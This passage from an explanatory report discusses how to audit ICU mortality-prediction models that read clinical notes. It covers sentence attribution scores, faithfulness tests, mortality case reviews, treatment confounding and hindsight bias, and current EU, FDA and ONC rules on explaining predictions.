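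The team also retrained the model. These are the F1 scores for predictions from the first 24 hours. "Central" clinicians are those who shared the most patients with colleagues.

| Training notes | White patients | Black patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.1 | 61.1 | −3.0 |
| All listed words removed | 63.8 | 63.7 | −0.1 |
| Listed words removed from central clinicians' notes only | 64.0 | 68.7 | +4.7 |

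Liu, Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the words reduces the disparity, and that removing only the central clinicians' words works better. The last row is a reason for caution, because a smaller edit moved the score for Black patients by another five points and left a gap larger than the original, in the opposite direction. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and swings of this size could come from differences between training runs. Repeating the experiment in each row with several random seeds would show how much of the change comes from removing the words.

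### Sentence scores within a full audit

Liu, Glocker and colleagues set out five stages for a medical algorithm audit, adapted from a general framework by Raji and colleagues. The first, scoping, defines what the model is for. The second, mapping, lists the ways it could fail and ranks them by severity, frequency and, where useful, how easily staff would notice them. The third gathers the data, the model and earlier test results. For a notes model, this material should include the rules for preparing the text, the list of copies and the results of the faithfulness tests. The last two stages are testing the model and deciding what to change.

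Sentence scores are used mainly in the testing stage, which has three parts. The coded sample is used for exploratory error analysis, which looks for what the errors have in common. The group comparison is a form of subgroup testing, which measures performance in particular kinds of patient. The edited notes are used for adversarial testing, which changes the input to provoke a failure.

One example is a model for detecting hip fractures. Reviewers noticed that its errors often involved abnormal bones or joints. They then labelled every such case in the data and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. Without this labelling, they would have known only that abnormal bones or joints were common among the errors.

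Most hospitals can't inspect a commercial model's internals, but they can use occlusion and edited notes if they can submit new text and get back a predicted risk. Retraining usually requires the developer, but a hospital that finds a fault can still add human checks, stop using the model for the affected patients, or withdraw it. The paper also suggests agreeing in advance on a minimum performance below which use stops immediately.

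*Toward universal representations of the living* (2026) proposes a check that suits the problem Adam and colleagues identified. The auditor freezes the part of the model that turns a record into a vector, then trains a small classifier on the vectors to predict something they shouldn't contain, such as the hospital or department. Race or a treatment-limitation order could be the target instead. If the classifier succeeds, the information is available to the model's last layer, but only editing the notes can show that the prediction uses it. The same paper recommends repeating audits over successive time windows, citing kidney-injury models that kept ranking patients well while their calibration deteriorated.

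### Following the risk as records arrive

In November 2026, Bao and colleagues proposed a different kind of audit trail, in which an agent called Decision2Care chooses which record to retrieve next, such as a scan report or a set of observations, and logs the probability of death after each one. For a woman with bleeding in the brain, who died, the estimated 30-day risk of death rose from 0.55 with the diagnosis alone to 0.79 after a CT report described several areas of bleeding and developing herniation (brain tissue being forced out of place). For a man with the same diagnosis, who survived, the estimate fell from 0.60 to 0.08 after observations that he was oriented and obeying commands. No later record changed either estimate by more than 0.05.

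A trail like this is easier to follow than a list of Shapley values, and each number is a real prediction from the records retrieved so far. But its unit is a whole record, so it doesn't show which sentence of the CT report mattered. Credit also depends on the order of retrieval, so the first record to mention a comfort-care decision gets all the credit for it. In the 72 cases that clinicians reviewed, the agent had retrieved a median of 54% of the available records, and the rest could not have affected its estimate.

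Bao's team also ran occlusion tests on whole records, which are stronger evidence than the trail. In a separate test on 546 emergency admissions, the agent made four wrong diagnoses with high confidence, and each time its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report. When the agent repeated the diagnosis without that report, it got three of the four right. In patients with pancreatitis, removing two enzyme results lowered accuracy by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source had no effect.

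Reviewing only confident errors misses correct predictions reached through flawed reasoning, which Liu, Glocker and colleagues would also count as errors. Treatment-limitation orders are an obvious possible cause, and Bao's team accept that the mortality estimates may partly reflect early decisions to limit care. The test for the invented model would also work here. An auditor would find patients whose retrieved records mention a limit on treatment, remove those statements and run the prediction again. The agent took a median of 2.2 seconds per mortality prediction, so testing 200 patients with one control edit each would take about 15 minutes.

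## Reviewing a patient's care: what sentence scores can and cannot support

A model audit is meant to find faults in software, but once a hospital stores sentence scores, a doctor judging whether colleagues treated a dead patient properly can also see them. Suppose a patient dies on day six, and the sentence that raised the model's estimate most was "lactate 4.8", from hour 9. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. The sentence's score is not evidence that staff missed something.

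### How hospitals review care

The Healthcare Quality Improvement Partnership (HQIP) promotes clinical audit in England. Its *Criteria and indicators of best practice in clinical audit* (2018) describes clinical audit as a cycle in which staff act on the results to bring practice into line with the standards. The 2002 definition from NICE, England's guideline body, adds that later monitoring should confirm the improvement. Midlands Partnership NHS Foundation Trust quotes this definition in *Clinical audit*.

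The predicted risk of death plays no part in this cycle, so sentence scores can at most help an auditor find a relevant note.

A mortality review looks at one patient's care as a whole. National Quality Board's *National Guidance on Learning from Deaths* (2017) describes three levels of scrutiny in the English health service: certifying the death, reviewing the case record, and a full investigation. Hospitals must review at least the following deaths:

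- those where the family or staff raised a significant concern about care
- those of patients with learning disabilities or severe mental illness
- those in a specialty, diagnosis or treatment group where something has raised an alarm, such as a high death rate
- those in areas where patients are not expected to die, such as some planned operations
- those that bear on improvement work the hospital is doing or planning
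- a further sample of other deaths

The usual method is structured judgement review, in which the reviewer writes explicit comments on each phase of care and scores it. Patient Safety Learning's *Using the structured judgement review method* lists phases that include the first 24 hours, ongoing care, procedures and end-of-life care, followed by an assessment of care overall. On the form in the Royal College of Physicians' *Guidance for healthcare organisations* (2024), scores run from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). At one English hospital, a case goes to a higher-level review if the overall score is below 3 (Salisbury NHS Foundation Trust, *SFT Mortality Structured Judgement Review Tool*, 2022).

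When a hospital invites the College to review its records, at least two reviewers grade each case separately where possible, then meet to agree on a grade. They ask for the full notes, drug charts, scans and minutes of team meetings, and they judge the care against the guidelines in force at the time.

Even trained reviewers disagree when they score the same notes. Hutchinson, Coster and colleagues (2013), in *A structured judgement method to enhance mortality case note review*, report an intraclass correlation of 0.52 between physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. The National Quality Board warns that reviews vary too much between reviewers to support comparisons between hospitals. Highlighting a sentence could make reviewers agree more often by drawing their attention to the same line, without making their judgements more accurate.

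### Five conclusions a reviewer might draw

| Conclusion from "lactate 4.8" at the top of the list | Can the score support it? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This sentence explains the estimate | Yes, if the method passes the faithfulness tests | A rerun without the statement and all its copies |
| This finding caused the death | No | The clinical course, test results and perhaps a post-mortem |
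| Staff should have acted on it | No | What staff knew, what they did, and the standard at the time |
| Care was poor | No | A review of the whole record, and sometimes interviews |
| Nothing else in the record mattered | Only a weaker claim about the model | A sufficiency test for the model; a full reading for the care |

If removing every mention of the lactate result lowers the model's mortality estimate from 45% to 30%, the reviewer can conclude that the estimate depended on that result, given the rest of the notes. This doesn't explain why the result raised the estimate.

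The second conclusion confuses the model's evidence with the patient's illness. A raised lactate is usually a sign of something else, such as an infection or bleeding. NHS England (2021) defines a "death due to a problem in care" as one that reviewers judge more likely than not to have resulted from problems in care. Such a problem is distinct from the cause of death. A patient can die of pneumonia (the cause) after a late dose of antibiotics (the problem in care), while the model relies mainly on a nurse's remark that the family has arrived.

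To judge whether staff should have acted, a reviewer first needs to know whether they did. If the model receives notes but no drug chart, "lactate 4.8" can get the same score whether antibiotics followed after twenty minutes or after ten hours. The National Quality Board also warns in its guidance against looking for one decisive moment. When problems in care contribute to a death, there tend to be several, and probably none would have caused it alone. A ranked list of sentences is poorly suited to finding such a series of problems.

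The best evidence against the fourth conclusion comes from a study by Hutchinson's team, in which 40 physicians reviewed the care of 1,566 patients with chronic lung disease or heart failure at 20 English hospitals. Among patients whose care received an overall score, care fell short of good practice for 21 of the 117 who died (18%) and 290 of the 1,447 who survived (20%). The scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. These were general hospital patients, so the ICU figures may differ, but death was a poor guide to the quality of their care. There is no obvious reason to expect a sentence that helps predict death to be a better guide.

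An auditor can test whether the three top-scoring statements alone reproduce the model's mortality estimate. If they do, the model needed little else to reach it. But those statements may not mention what a reviewer most needs to find, such as a drug error on day four.

### How treatment changes the scores

A mortality model learns from patients who were already receiving treatment. Its scores therefore reflect the risk that remained after the usual treatment, which can be much lower than the risk from the same condition untreated.

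An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose patients with a high lactate have a 15% risk of death if treatment is prompt and 40% if it is late, and other patients have a 10% risk. Staff treat 90% of the high-lactate patients promptly. A model that can't see the timing of treatment learns their average risk:

0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 40% = 17.5%

The sentence "lactate 4.8" then adds 0.65 to the log-odds. If staff always treated these patients late, the model would learn a risk of 40%, and the same sentence would add 1.79. A warning sign scores lower the more reliably staff respond to it. A reviewer who used the scores to judge urgency could therefore dismiss the findings that every competent team acts on. If this patient was one of the few who were treated late, the true risk was 40%, more than twice the model's estimate.

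Treatment can make a risk factor look protective. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned that asthma lowered the risk of death from pneumonia. Hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment more than made up for the extra risk. A faithful explanation of the model would list asthma as lowering the estimated risk, but giving these patients less treatment for that reason would be dangerous.

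Withdrawing treatment has the opposite effect and can make a wrong prediction look right. Suppose a model gives 100 patients an 80% risk of death, although only 60 would die with full treatment. Staff, influenced by the estimate, withdraw treatment from 50 of them, and all 50 die. If the other 50 are typical of the group, 30 of them die too. That makes 80 deaths, so the model appears perfectly calibrated. A reviewer who opens one of these records finds a prediction of death and a list of grim sentences, both seemingly consistent with the patient's death. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' warning about self-fulfilling prophecies therefore applies to the explanation as well, because the death also seems to confirm the sentences that supported the estimate.

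### When the model repeats the clinicians' own judgement

Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, found a related problem in an ICU model that used MIMIC-III measurements and drug records but no notes. For each day of a stay, the model predicted sepsis, a heart attack, and treatment with the antibiotic vancomycin. The next-day AUROCs were 0.876, 0.823 and 0.833.

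Kaji and colleagues had removed the inputs that most obviously gave away the outcomes. The heart-attack model didn't receive troponin, the blood test that defined the outcome, and the vancomycin model didn't receive earlier doses of vancomycin. But in the example patients, attention still fell on drugs doctors had ordered: nitroglycerin, a treatment for heart attacks, in the heart-attack model; an antibiotic and a drug that protects the stomach in severely ill patients in the sepsis model; and another antibiotic and a drug that raises blood pressure in the vancomycin model. The team concludes that a model relying mainly on such inputs would "simply reflect the clinician's previous assessments back at them."

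The conclusion is plausible, but the attention weights are weak evidence for it. Each variable's weights add up to 1 over the stay, so they show on which days the model weighted that variable most. They don't show that nitroglycerin mattered more than heart rate or, as the paper acknowledges, whether a variable raised or lowered the predicted risk. Deleting the nitroglycerin records and rerunning the model would be a much better test.

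Some of the paper's own interpretations show how easily a highlight can be given a clinical explanation. The paper suggests that two drugs that lower blood pressure got attention because doctors often use them in patients whose pressure is already low from sepsis, even though they would normally be expected to withhold them. It suggests that warfarin, which prevents clots, got attention because doctors stop it. Since the weights don't show whether a drug's mention raised or lowered the predicted risk, almost any highlighted drug can be explained by its use or by its absence.

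In a mortality review, sentence scores can make a treatment look like the cause of death. If "started on norepinephrine" raises the predicted risk of death, the reason may be that doctors start norepinephrine when they think a patient is in shock, and the drug may well have been keeping the patient alive.

### What nobody wrote down, and what only hindsight shows

Reviewers often criticise what is missing. One of Hutchinson's reviewers made eight comments on the admission of a patient with heart failure, whose care scored 1 out of 6. Six were about something missing or poorly recorded, including no blood gas test, no documented oxygen and no comment on the requested investigations. The reviewer later added that nobody had talked to the family.

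Attribution can't reveal any of this, because an absent sentence has no score. An auditor could add "blood gas: severe acidosis" to the notes, but this would only show how the sentence changes the model's estimate, not whether the patient had acidosis or staff should have tested for it. Poor documentation can even make the explanation look cleaner, since there are fewer sentences to rank.

Knowing a patient's outcome can bias a reviewer's judgment of the care even without a model. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists case descriptions that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Ratings of appropriate care were 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent. Hutchinson reported similar scores for patients who died and those who survived, which suggests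 that the bias isn't always so strong, though real cases differ in more than their outcome.

Highlighting sentences could worsen a reviewer's hindsight bias. The doctor on duty at hour 9 had a lactate result among dozens of other results and several other patients to look after. The reviewer sees the same result highlighted, by a model trained on which patients later died, beside the record of a death. A sentence's score may also depend on notes written later. For example, an explanation of a prediction at hour 48 can rank a sentence from hour 9 first because of something a nurse wrote at hour 40. Rerunning the model on only the notes available at hour 9 removes the influence of later notes, but it still doesn't show what a competent doctor would have done.

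### The dispute over explaining individual predictions

If explanations support so few conclusions about a patient, perhaps hospitals shouldn't show them for individual patients at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) come close to saying so in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*.

1. Most explanations come from a second method applied to the finished model, and they only approximate what it does. For any one patient the approximation may be wrong, and the clinician can't tell when.
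2. Even a correct explanation leaves a gap for the reader to fill. A heatmap may mark part of a lung on an X-ray without showing whether the model used a sign of pneumonia or an artefact of the image. People tend to assume that it used whatever they would have used.
3. What clinicians really want to know is whether the model works. Testing it thoroughly, on the hospital's own patients and elsewhere, answers that more directly.

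They therefore advise against requiring a model to be explainable before it is used in care, but they see a role for explanations in developing models and auditing them across many patients.

In *Explainability and artificial intelligence in medicine*, a reply in the same journal, Sandeep Reddy (2022) defended explainability. Amann and colleagues (2022) took a middle position in *To explain or not to explain?* after studying a system that detects cardiac arrest during emergency calls. They concluded that the value of an explanation depends on the setting, the users, the system's role in the decision and how well it has been validated.

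The critics' best argument is that validation measures average performance, while a clinician has to decide about one patient. A model can be well calibrated overall and still give a patient a 67% risk because it missed the cancellation of a comfort-care plan. The doctor at the bedside can't learn of that error from a validation study, but might from a highlighted sentence. The sceptics can answer that the highlighting helps only if doctors use it to catch the error, and the experiments on clinicians' decisions so far give little reason to expect that they will.

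Notes are an easier case than X-rays. Deleting a sentence and rerunning the model gives the model's actual output for the edited record, not an approximation. That weakens the first objection for sentence deletion, but the objection still applies in full to attention weights and partly to Shapley values. The second objection remains. If the highlighted sentence is "Lactate 4.8, d/w family", most doctors will assume that the lactate value mattered, when the model may have responded to the discussion with the family. With text, an auditor can at least test this by deleting half the sentence and rerunning the model.

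The critics have a reasonable case when someone wants to challenge a particular estimate and can edit the notes to check it. But the sceptics' conclusion holds when the question is whether staff treated the patient well. The dispute is about whether an explanation correctly describes the model, and even a perfectly faithful explanation doesn't describe the care.

### Using the scores without being led by them

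Reviewers can reasonably use sentence scores to find passages to check in a long record. The mortality estimates that the scores explain can also help them choose which deaths to review.

The highlights work best for finding passages after a reviewer has read the notes, when they may point to something the reviewer missed, such as a short remark in a nursing note at 04:00. Keyword search can also find some of these passages, and it is better for checking an explicit criterion. A search for antibiotics, for example, finds every mention and not only those that affected the estimate.

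The most useful deaths to review are probably those of patients with a low predicted risk, for the same reason that hospitals already review deaths after operations that patients normally survive. A low predicted risk followed by death may point to a problem in care, but it may also come from a sudden event after the cut-off or a bad prediction, so it is only a reason to review the record.

The hospital also has to review some deaths that the model did not pick out. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Mortality Case Record Review (NMCRR) programme resources* (2020) puts the share of acute hospital deaths thought to be potentially preventable at 3–5%. Suppose a unit has 200 deaths, of which 8 (4%) are potentially preventable, and the model picks out 50 deaths that include 5 of the 8. If reviewers read only those 50, they will miss the other 3. A random sample of 30 from the remaining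 150 has about a 51% chance of missing all three, and a sample of 60 has a 21% chance. The National Quality Board allows practical samples, such as some deaths from each weekday, but estimating how many cases the model misses requires a random sample.

A review could then proceed in this order:

1. Someone outside the review picks the cases, mixing those the model selected with random ones, and doesn't tell the reviewers which are which.
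2. Two clinicians who did not treat the patient read the full notes, drug charts and scans, without the estimate or the highlights.
3. Each writes comments and grades every phase of care.
4. Only then do they see the highlights, and they read each one in its original note.
5. They record any change to a grade and the passage that justified it.

The last step lets the hospital check whether the highlights are helping. They are useful if reviewers change grades because they found an overlooked drug error. But if grades mostly fall after reviewers see grim sentences they had already read, the highlights are probably adding to hindsight bias.

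### What current rules ask of explanations

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III (European Commission, *Article 86*, text as of 27 July 2026). Medical-device software usually becomes high-risk by a different route. It qualifies if a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, must assess the software or the product it protects (Taylor Wessing, *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?*). An ICU mortality model that is high-risk only for that reason falls outside Article 86.

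Systems that also fit a use in Annex III, such as triage of emergency patients, may be an exception. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that, under the draft guidance, these triage systems may also be medical devices. A model that ranks patients who have already spent 48 hours in intensive care doesn't look much like emergency triage, but one that helps decide who gets the last ICU bed might.

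Where Article 86 applies, the hospital has to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't have to provide sentence scores. "The estimate prompted a senior review, and the consultant then decided on the basis of the scan" would be closer to the required explanation than a list of Shapley values.

Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* gives 2 August 2028 as the new start of the high-risk requirements for medical devices, a year later than planned. The date for Annex III systems is now 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, so a hospital shouldn't assume that the postponement covers it.

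**United States: medical devices.** FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on which decision-support software counts as a medical device. It is not binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law. Software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitors
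- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement
- it lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software

Explanations are relevant to the fourth condition. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the training data and the validation results, along with relevant facts about the patient, such as missing inputs. It adds that it helps to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. Sentence scores could contribute to that understanding, but they would not provide most of the other recommended information.

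Highlights also don't help software meant for urgent decisions meet the FDA's fourth condition, because the agency considers a professional unlikely to have time to review the basis for the output. One of its examples, which is close to the models here, is software that predicts in-hospital death from near real-time physiological measurements to guide immediate escalation of care. Such software remains a device under FDA oversight. By contrast, the agency doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant, if the tool relies on patient characteristics and published evidence and a professional reviews the output. A notes model that predicts once at 48 hours falls between these two examples, but using it to summon a rapid-response team would put it much closer to the first.

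In the United States, from January 2025, certified health-record software that supplied a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered, including who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and its performance. The government finalised a rule called HTI-5 on 26 October 2026, which removes both this requirement and the developers' duty to apply risk management to the tools. The text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), sets the effective date at 60 days after publication. Publication on 28 October makes that 27 December 2026, though some parts take effect on 1 January 2027.

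The change removes information that an auditor needs to interpret sentence scores. It doesn't remove a right to the scores themselves, because none of the 31 attributes was an explanation of an individual prediction. A hospital buying a mortality model should now require that information in the contract, together with access to the model version, the training cut-off and a way to submit edited notes.

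### The record to keep for each explained prediction

The hospital should save the record when the model makes the prediction, because it is hard to reconstruct after a death. Staff correct notes, add late entries and replace software, so a rerun six months later may not reproduce what anyone saw at the time.

| What to save | Why a reviewer will need it |
|---|---|
| Model version, and its latest faithfulness and calibration results | Test results for one version may not hold for the next |
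| The exact text the model received, with each note's category, chart time and store time | Shows what was available at the cut-off, and allows a rerun |
| Text the model did not receive, and why: too late, too long, filtered out or missing | This text has no score, which doesn't make it unimportant |
| The estimate as a probability and in log-odds, with any alarm threshold | Gives the scores a scale |
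| Attribution method, comparison input, sampling settings and random seed | Two correct methods can rank the same sentences differently |
| Top statements in both directions, with their copies and their places in the original notes | Lets the reviewer read each one in context, including evidence for survival |
| The estimate after removing the top statement and all its copies | Supports the one conclusion that attribution can justify |
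| Orders to limit treatment, and major treatments already under way | Warns that the model may be repeating the staff's own judgement |
| Who saw the estimate and the highlights, when, and what they decided next | Needed to judge whether the prediction influenced the outcome |
| In a care review, the grades before and after seeing the highlights | Shows whether the highlights changed the judgement, and on what evidence |

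If storage or staff time is short, the most important records to keep are the exact text, the model version and the log of who saw what. An auditor can use the text and a working copy of the model to recalculate the estimate and the scores later, but needs the log to check whether the doctor had seen them before deciding to stop treatment.
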